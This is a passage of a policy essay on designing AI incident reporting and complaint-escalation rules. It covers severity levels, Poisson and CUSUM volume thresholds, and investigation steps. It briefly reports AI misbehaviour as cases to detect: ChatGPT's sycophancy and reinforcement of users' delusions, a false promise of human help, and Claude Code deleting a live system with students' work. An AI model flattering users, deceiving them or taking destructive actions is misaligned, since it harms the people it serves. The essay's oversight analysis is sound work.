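One argument for this approach is that users discover problems nobody thought to test for. They can already share these on social media, but problems that make good posts get more attention there, as ChatGPT's sycophancy did in April 2025. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives with severe "spiritual delusions" that had developed over weeks, but these accounts did not lead to a rollback like the one that followed the complaints about sycophancy. Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts on X helped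 show how many people objected to the flattery, while Reddit threads read as separate personal stories. They acknowledge that the delusions were probably also harder to fix.

Two projects unrelated to chatbots suggest that combined reports are harder to dismiss than single ones. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla collected reports from people who regretted watching videos on YouTube. It found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of those videos, and that people who did not speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. In the other project, FairFare, drivers for ride-hailing apps pooled data about their pay, which helped them organise and led to legislation.

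Each of these projects covered one problem that people already suspected. A general channel for complaints about ChatGPT would be harder to run, because the people running it would need to recognise problems that nobody had named yet.

Dai and colleagues also make a democratic argument. Efforts to involve the public in AI usually take place before release and ask what rules a model should follow. But citizens can keep objecting to a government after electing it, and people who live with an AI system should have a similar chance to object to what it does. The comparison is limited because a reporting channel gives people no power to remove the system. The channel depends on someone with that power agreeing, or being obliged, to act on the reports.

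### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and identified seven choices that define a reporting system. The table below applies them to California's portal.

| Design choice | Options | California's portal |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning how to prevent harm, or holding someone responsible | Some of both |
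| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and others | The public and developers report to a state agency |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and security |
| How far the danger has gone | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or actual harm | Mostly actual harm, plus some cases of deception by a model |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for the public |
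| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing or publishing information, an audit or regulatory action | An annual report to the legislature, among other things |

A reporting system's purpose affects most of its other design choices. An engineer may describe a mistake freely if the purpose is to learn from it, but will be more careful if the report could lead to a fine. Wei and Heim found that few systems manage to serve both learning and enforcement, and suggest building separate ones. An AI company's employees could report near misses to a body that does not punish anyone, while users send complaints to a regulator that can audit the company.

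They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. In a study of one hospital emergency department, staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, families and risk managers also found some. Different people can also notice different signs of harm from AI. Brooks's relatives noticed his distress before he did, while only OpenAI could see how many other users were having similar conversations.

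### Objections to shared reporting

People have little to gain from reporting to a system that offers them no remedy. Dai and colleagues suggest paying for reports that turn out to describe a real problem, or publishing summaries that show what people's reports contributed to. Payment would attract speculative reports as well as useful ones, and seems a poor way to reach someone who is grieving or ashamed. A report option inside the product might help more, because users would not have to find another website.

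More reports also take longer to sort. If a channel received 100,000 a year, reading each for five minutes would take about 8,300 hours, roughly a year's work for five full-time staff. Staff could instead read a random sample of 400 in about 33 hours and estimate, to within about 5 percentage points, what share of all reports describe a particular problem. A sample would probably miss a single report of a death, however, so software or staff would still need to check every report for grave harm. Forms like FLARE-AI's can reduce the work by asking the relevant questions at the start.

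Privacy is harder to protect when one report goes to several organisations. A chatbot transcript may contain someone's medical history or details about a relative who never agreed to share them. FLARE-AI lets the user choose the recipients, and a channel can also collect less information. The test that Dai and colleagues used on vaccine reports needed only each person's age group and sex. But an engineer who wants to reproduce a chatbot's failure often needs the conversation. Some channels could therefore start with a short report and ask for the transcript only if investigators need it.

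A competitor or an organised group could flood a shared channel with false reports, and the surge of complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows how hard it can be to tell false reports from genuine ones. Dai and colleagues suggest checking a subset of reports against other information. A developer can look for the reported conversation in its own records, but an outside organisation may have nothing to check against. An outside body would therefore be safer treating a surge as a reason to request data than as a reason to accuse a company publicly.

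Wei and Heim's aviation example suggests that overlapping reporting systems can help. Most reports of wildlife hitting aircraft come through one US system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of all reports and add information to another 7% that someone else has also reported. This may weaken the last objection, which is that AI already has enough public incident databases, regulators that accept complaints and developers' own forms, so another website could add to the confusion.

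Shared reporting channels work only if they can exchange reports and recognise duplicates. If a user sends one complaint to OpenAI, the FTC and California, and all three publish their totals, the same event could look like three. If every copy used a common format and had the same reference number, analysts could combine the details and count the event once.

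## Designing escalation rules by severity and volume

In the cases so far, no organisation seems to have acted because complaints passed a preset number. One regulator acted on a single report in one case and waited for hundreds in another, while OpenAI's helpdesk did not escalate a clear account of psychological harm.

| Case | Channel | Reports when someone acted | Delay | What prompted action | What people missed |
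|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2025 | Rating buttons, public posts | Not published | About 3 weeks to an investigation | Reports became frequent and persistent | The link between a jump in complaints and that day's server change |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Feedback command, public posts | Not published | 34 days to reverse the first change | Customers' objections and reproducible examples | Faults that staff could not reproduce at first |
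| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Public posts, ratings | Not published | 2 days to a decision, then 24 hours to roll back | Users' reactions after release | Testers' unease and the emails of March |
| Allan Brooks, May 2025 | Helpdesk | 1 person's complaint | No known escalation | Nothing | A plain report of psychological harm |
| ChatGPT complaints to the FTC | Government form | About 200, at least 7 of them grave | No known response | Nothing known | An early report of ChatGPT falsely promising human help |
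| Tesla phantom braking | Complaints to NHTSA | 354 | About 3 months to an investigation | A rising number of complaints | Complaints that owners had sent only to Tesla |
| Waymo and school buses | Television report | 1 | A few weeks to an investigation | Danger to children | Waymo's first fixes had not worked |

The number of reports had little to do with how quickly people acted. NHTSA opened one investigation after a single report and another after 354. The severity of the possible harm mattered more, as did whether anyone could check the report. Waymo's taxi was caught on video, and anyone could get GPT-4o to praise a silly idea, but Anthropic's engineers could not see most of the bad answers that users described.

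Outcomes also depended on whether a complaint reached someone with the authority to act on it. OpenAI could withdraw its own update within days, whereas the FTC does not resolve individual complaints. In Brooks's case, the company had the authority, but the people who read his complaint did not pass it to anyone who could act on it.

A written rule can deal with both problems by using two independent triggers to send complaints to someone with authority: a severity trigger for a single grave complaint and a volume trigger for many similar ones. Combining severity and frequency into a single score is riskier. On the example grid that NHTSA uses to rank car faults, a potentially fatal fault scores green at the two lowest frequencies if drivers would probably notice it. That may be sensible when the frequency is reliable, but a low count of complaints may only mean that few victims complain,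 so it shouldn't lower the priority of a severe one.

### Severity levels

Medical device companies already have to sort complaints this way. Health Canada's *Handling complaints about medical devices (GUI-0065)*, a guide for companies that sell devices in Canada, suggests three levels of risk. A critical case carries a reasonable probability of death or serious harm to health, a major case involves temporary harm or a remote chance of serious harm, and a minor case is unlikely to harm anyone's health.

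A chatbot company could adapt these levels as follows. The deadlines are examples, though one hour is also OpenAI's target for reviewing an alert before it goes to a user's trusted contact.

| Alleged or narrowly avoided harm | Reports needed | Who must see it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or risk to life, such as a suicide plan, a threat to kill or a lethal drug dose | One | An on-call safety lead who can restrict an account or withdraw a feature | 1 hour |
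| Serious injury or crisis, such as a delusional breakdown, stalking or a stay in hospital | One | A reviewer with mental health or safety training | 24 hours |
| Reversible loss, such as a wrong charge or deleted files that have a backup | Several alike, or a volume trigger | The engineers responsible for the product | 5 working days |
| Annoyance, such as a dull or wordy answer | A volume trigger | Product staff, as a weekly count | Weekly |

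Health Canada tells companies to state a limit in hours or days instead of writing "immediately" or "as soon as possible". OpenAI says it aims to review user reports "as quickly as possible", which would not meet that standard because nobody can show that the company has missed that aim.

An irreparable loss belongs at least one level higher. When Claude Code deleted a live system holding two and a half years of students' work, the harm was not physical, but a five-day wait could have ended any chance of recovering the data.

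One credible report is enough to escalate at the top two levels, so the rule has to define "credible". A report should count as credible if it describes a specific person who may be in danger. It doesn't have to be proven, since that is the investigator's job. The complaint accusing OpenAI of stealing a user's "soulprint" would meet this test because the user also wrote that they were struggling and felt very alone.

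Staff often won't know how serious a complaint is. Health Canada advises companies to treat an unknown hazard as a higher risk, with shorter deadlines, until they know more. Under that rule, Brooks's first message would have gone to a trained reviewer within a day, even if helpdesk staff had never seen a case like his.

The severity levels also need descriptions of psychological harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tried them on ten incidents. Two of these were psychological harm from chatbots and the large numbers of sexualised images that users had made with xAI's Grok. On a five-level severity scale, neither reached level 4, "severe", in any category, though both reached level 3 in several. The scale had no descriptions that fitted distress, emotional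 dependence or loss of dignity. The criteria flagged both cases only because they let the researchers score related incidents as a group.

Another of the ten tests shows the danger of asking about causes too early. OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The case failed the first step of the criteria because the AI had not caused the attack. That may be the right way to decide whether governments should coordinate a response, but a company that receives a warning about a user should escalate it before working out what part the AI played.

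Gomez and colleagues also recommend adjusting severity ratings for the person affected, since a chatbot that agrees with everything is more dangerous to someone with psychosis. Companies already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but the researchers found that they don't use this information when rating severity. A simple rule would raise a complaint by one severity level if it concerns a child or someone already in crisis.

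The table includes narrowly avoided harm because most warnings arrive before anyone is hurt. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Canadian medical device makers have 10 days to report an incident that led to a death or a serious decline in someone's health, and 30 days to report one that didn't but could if it happened again. A user who reports a lethal dose in a chatbot's answer without having taken it gives the company the same information as a victim would.

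Praise can also be a warning sign, as with the admiring emails OpenAI's leaders received in March 2025. A severity trigger should therefore consider what happened in the conversation as well as whether the writer is unhappy.

Even a large company can have staff read every very serious complaint. Suppose a helpdesk receives 3 million requests a year and 1 in 1,000 describes a crisis. Spending an hour on each of these takes 3,000 hours. If the software that finds them also wrongly flags 1% of the other requests, staff have about 30,000 more to dismiss. At two minutes each, that adds 1,000 hours, for a total of 4,000 hours, or a year's work for two or three people.

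### A weekly threshold

For the volume trigger, return to the imaginary chatbot with 2 million weekly users and a baseline of 40 complaints a week. The count will vary even if nothing changes. If people complain independently of one another, the counts follow what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and their standard deviation (a measure of their usual spread) is the square root of the average. A common rule sets the threshold three standard deviations above the baseline:

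threshold = 40 + 3 × √40 = 40 + 3 × 6.3 = 59

With no fault, the count reaches 59 or more in about 0.29% of weeks, or once in 345. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023), which gives customer complaints as one use for such thresholds, calls the average wait for the first alarm the average run length. Here it is nearly seven years. But a company tracks more than one kind of complaint. If it has 20 categories, each with a baseline of 40, the number of false alarms in a year is:

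20 categories × 52 weeks × 0.0029 = 3

Three false alarms a year is manageable, but the threshold can take months to catch a small fault. When Claude's routing error began in 2025, it affected 0.8% of requests to one model. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of the imaginary chatbot's users, or 16,000 people, and 1 in 2,000 of them complains each week. Those 8 extra complaints raise the weekly average to 48. The count would then reach 59 in only about one week in fifteen, so the company would wait more than three months on average for an alarm.

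At its worst, the routing error affected 16% of requests. A fault affecting 16% of the chatbot's users would add 160 complaints a week, bringing the total to about 200, an increase that would be obvious without statistics.

### Adding up small excesses

The weekly threshold is slow because it treats each week separately. Five weeks of 50 complaints are much stronger evidence than one, but none of them reaches 59. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method that the statistician E. S. Page developed in the mid-twentieth century, carries the evidence forward. Each week, the company adds the complaints above a reference level to a running total, which can't fall below zero:

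new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's complaints − 44)

The reference level of 44 is halfway between the baseline of 40 and the average of 48 that the company wants to detect. In a normal week, the count is usually below 44 and the total falls back towards zero. When the average rises to 48, the total grows by about 4 a week. The company raises an alarm when the total reaches 25.

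In this invented example, the fault begins in week 3:

| Week | Complaints | Complaints minus 44 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | −6 | 0 |
| 2 | 41 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 45 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 52 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 47 | 3 | 12 |
| 6 | 50 | 6 | 18 |
| 7 | 43 | −1 | 17 |
| 8 | 54 | 10 | 27: alarm |

The alarm comes in the sixth week of the fault, although no single week reached 59 complaints. By a standard approximation, this rule takes about seven weeks on average to detect 8 extra complaints a week, compared with about fifteen for the weekly threshold. It also raises slightly fewer false alarms, about two a year across the 20 categories. A large fault still triggers the alarm in the first week, since 200 complaints would bring the total to 156.

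Research on other kinds of data shows the same advantage. *An Approach to Statistical Process Control* (2019) found that a CUSUM could detect a trend long before a simple threshold. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) compared the two kinds of method on records of escalator faults and repairs. The CUSUM showed strong evidence of a change by the 16th observation, while the simple threshold never raised an alarm, even at a sensitive setting.

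The main drawback is that the company must decide in advance what size of increase to look for. With a reference level of 44, a fault that adds 4 complaints a week makes the running total drift up and down without growing steadily. *CGR-CUSUM* (Gomon, 2022) points out that most similar methods for monitoring medical care need the expected increase as an input. The paper instead estimates the increase from the data, and tries this approach on a Dutch register of joint replacements. A chatbot company could get some of the same benefit more simply by keeping two running totals, one for small increases and one for large ones.

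### Adjusting the counts

Several things other than a fault can raise the count, and the company needs to correct for them because neither rule does.

If the chatbot grows from 2 million to 2.4 million users, the expected number of complaints rises from 40 to 48, the same increase as with the fault. The company should therefore set the baseline as a rate, here 20 complaints per million active users, and recalculate the expected count each week.

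Counting complaints separately for each model version makes a fault in one version easier to notice, but it also produces more false alarms. Suppose the fault affects only one version, which has a tenth of the users. That version's weekly count rises from 4 to 12, which is much easier to notice than a rise from 40 to 48. A threshold of 10, three standard deviations above 4, would detect the fault in about three weeks out of four. But ten versions and 20 categories make 200 counts to watch, and at that threshold they would produce about 85 false alarms a year. Raising the threshold to 12 cuts false alarms to about ten a year and still detects the fault in more than half of all weeks.

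These counts should appear next to the date of each release and an automatic note listing everything that has changed in the previous 48 hours. In August 2025, such a note would have shown Anthropic's server change to whoever was reading the complaints.

Complaints come in bursts because people read the same news story, see the same post or suffer the same outage, so real counts vary more than the square root rule predicts. If the standard deviation were 12.6 instead of 6.3, a threshold of 59 would produce roughly 80 false alarms a year across the 20 categories, rather than three. The company should measure the spread in its own past weeks and set the limit from that, which in this case would be 78 at three standard deviations. The wider limit makes small faults harder to detect, which is another reason to split the counts by version.

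The company should count complaints by user, so that one user who writes fifty times counts once and two users who report the same fault count as two. NHTSA removed duplicates from Tesla's records before it totalled the complaints about phantom braking.

**Organised campaigns.** Signs of a campaign include identical wording, many new accounts and a large number of complaints within a few hours. The company should keep these complaints, because people with a genuine problem also use templates, but it can count complaints both with and without them. If only the count that includes them sets off an alarm, someone should contact a sample of the complainants before engineers look for a fault.

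The company should also exclude recent weeks from the baseline and, after any alarm, keep the old baseline until someone has explained the alarm. If it recalculates the baseline every week from the previous four, a fault that lasts a month becomes part of the baseline and stops looking unusual. Claude's routing error had gone on for 30 days before Anthropic began to deploy the fix.

### Harm that is already in the baseline

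Half of the hypothetical chatbot's 40 weekly complaints come from people it has harmed, and they represent 1,000 victims a week. As long as the number of victims stays the same, neither the weekly threshold nor the CUSUM will raise an alarm about them.

Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for harm that affects many people a little at a time, with no clear beginning or end. Reporting rules based on separate incidents tend to miss it. They suggest borrowing a method from finance, where companies compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. This requires agreement on what to measure. OpenAI has published estimates of users with signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, while Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential" in conversations with Claude, and nobody can usefully compare the two.

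Basing a tolerance on the usual level means accepting that level, however high it is. The Bank of England goes further by requiring financial firms to define the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable. An AI company could likewise set an absolute limit, such as the chatbot supporting a delusion in no more than 1 in 100,000 conversations, and check it by sampling conversations. Complaints can't show whether the company is within that limit, because people who believe the chatbot have no reason to complain.

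Even expert users may not report every harm. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), a study of doctors' feedback on AI note-taking tools at one institution, treats the results as signals that safety problems exist, not as a measure of how common they are. Some doctors may send more feedback than others, and a doctor can correct an error in a note without reporting it. The international standard ISO 10002, *Quality management — Customer satisfaction — Guidelines for complaints handling in organizations* (2018), makes the similar point that a lack of complaints to a business does not necessarily mean its customers are satisfied.

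### False alarms and delay

The right threshold depends on the consequences of a false alarm and of a delay. The table compares four rules for the imaginary chatbot, assuming that people complain independently.

| Rule | False alarms a year across 20 categories | Average wait to detect 8 extra complaints a week |
|---|---|---|
| 53 or more in a week (two standard deviations) | 29 | 4 weeks |
| 59 or more (three) | 3 | 15 weeks |
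| 66 or more (four) | 1 in about nine years | More than 2 years |
| CUSUM with an alarm at 25 | About 2 | About 7 weeks |

If each false alarm takes 20 hours to investigate, lowering the threshold from 59 to 53 adds about 520 hours of work a year. The company then finds the small fault 11 weeks sooner, and the fault affects 16,000 users in each of those weeks. The extra work is justified if the fault makes the chatbot recommend dangerous doses, though the company might reasonably keep the higher threshold if the fault only makes it wordy.

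The 20 categories should therefore have different thresholds, with lower ones for dangerous faults. A single threshold would be simpler, but the company would be as slow to notice bad medical advice as bad jokes.

Staff who investigate 29 false alarms may also give the thirtieth alarm less attention. Interpreting an alarm also requires training in statistics, and auditors found that training lacking at NHTSA in 2015.

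### From an alarm to a fix

The stages of handling a complaint in ISO 10002 run from receiving and tracking it, through investigation and response, to telling the person the decision and closing the case, according to the contents list published by DIN, the German standards institute. An alarm about an AI system needs similar stages, but engineers may have to limit the harm before they know its cause.

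Health Canada gives the example of an importer who hears from several hospitals that one batch of a device is failing dangerously. Before anyone has found the cause, the importer contacts the manufacturer, locks away its stock and tells customers to stop using the batch. OpenAI took a similar interim step in April 2025 when it changed ChatGPT's instructions before starting the full rollback.

The next task is to reproduce the fault. Device companies try to get hold of the device that failed, or another from the same batch. For a chatbot, engineers need the conversation, the exact model version and the settings, so the company has to keep old versions in working order. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, an engineer needs about 370 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with 18 attempts if it affects 16%. Some bugs are even harder to reproduce. Anthropic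 took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of one in Claude Code that appeared only after a session had sat idle for an hour.

Failure to reproduce a fault is not a good reason to leave it in place. In 2025, Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on its Sonnet 4 model "after extensive investigation", but removed the suspect software from that model anyway. The decision was sound because the bug was real on another model and the alternative software was only slightly less efficient. Reversing a change is harder to justify when users would lose something valuable.

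Investigators also need to find out how many people the fault has affected, including those who did not complain. They can do this without reading everyone's conversations:

1. Use the reported cases to write a description of the failure.
2. Run software that searches a random sample of conversations for it and returns only a count.
3. Let a small number of trained staff read a few of the matches, with names removed, to check that the software is right.
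4. Record who read what, and delete the copies when the investigation ends.

If the fault appears in 0.8% of conversations, a sample of 10,000 should contain about 80 examples. For a risk to life, the company might search every conversation and contact the people affected, which intrudes on privacy much more than sampling does. It should decide in advance which severity levels justify that.

Such a search is useful only if someone acts on the result. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Nolan that, in Brooks's case, the signal from OpenAI's own classifiers was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

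Someone must also have the authority to withdraw a change before the cause is certain, and the rule should name that person and a deputy for nights and weekends. Neither person's bonus or reputation should depend on the launch. They also need a safe version to restore. The version OpenAI restored in April 2025 was still sycophantic. In the most serious cases, legal deadlines for notifying a regulator may already be running.

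The last step is to tell the complainant what happened. ISO 10002 defines a complaint as an expression of dissatisfaction to which the person expects a response, even if they don't ask for one. In a useful reply, the company would say whether a person read the message, what it found and what it changed. After the 2026 faults, Anthropic published its findings, thanked the users whose reports had helped and reset usage limits for all subscribers. That response suited faults that had wasted people's time and money. Someone like Brooks would need a personal reply, and perhaps an offer of support.

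Replying to complainants can also improve the evidence. They can tell the company whether the problem has stopped, and people who see that a report led to action may be more willing to send another. But the company should not close the case just because complaints have fallen. It can search sampled conversations again a few weeks after the fix, much as Austin's school bus cameras kept recording Waymo's taxis after the recall.

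### The case against fixed thresholds

NHTSA has refused to set a fixed number of complaints since at least 2013, when an archive saved its page *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*. This policy makes sense because three reports of brake failure matter more than 300 of a rattling door, and a single report was enough in the Waymo case.

A fixed number also goes out of date. The threshold of 59 is right only for a chatbot with 2 million users, a certain feedback button and a certain amount of press coverage. *Move Fast and Mend Things* argues that AI changes too quickly for researchers and product teams to examine every possible harm in depth, and that automatic sorting of public posts could help them choose which to examine. But a threshold can't flag a new kind of harm until someone has created a category for it, because there is no baseline to exceed.

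Companies can also exploit a precise rule. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that exempted encrypted data from the duty to report a breach, under which companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An AI company could keep its complaint counts below a threshold by splitting one category into three or making the report button harder to find.

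Vague rules have not worked well either. Wei and Heim also report that when NHTSA was unclear about which documents car makers had to hand over, some denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. NHTSA's discretion has also led to long delays, even for possible defects with its highest risk rating, which no rule required it to investigate.

The EU's rules for financial firms show that a threshold can be precise without relying on one number. Gomez and colleagues list several measures the rules use to judge a computer failure, including whether it affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours or costs more than €100,000. The imaginary chatbot's fault would fall below the first threshold if it affected 0.8% of users (16,000 people) and exceed it if it affected 16% (320,000). California's law on advanced AI leaves out more failures because its threshold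 for a catastrophic risk is so high.

Most of the objections apply to thresholds that determine what a company must do. They are weaker if crossing a threshold only obliges a named person to look at the complaints and record a decision. Health Canada already requires a device company that decides not to investigate a complaint to record the reason, the date and who decided. Staff could still escalate a worrying pattern long before it reached the threshold, as NHTSA did with Waymo.

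An outside auditor should be able to read those records and see every change to the thresholds and categories. A company that raised its threshold the week before an alarm would have to explain why. Gomez and colleagues note that AI developers hold nearly all the early evidence of most kinds of incident and have the least incentive to report it.
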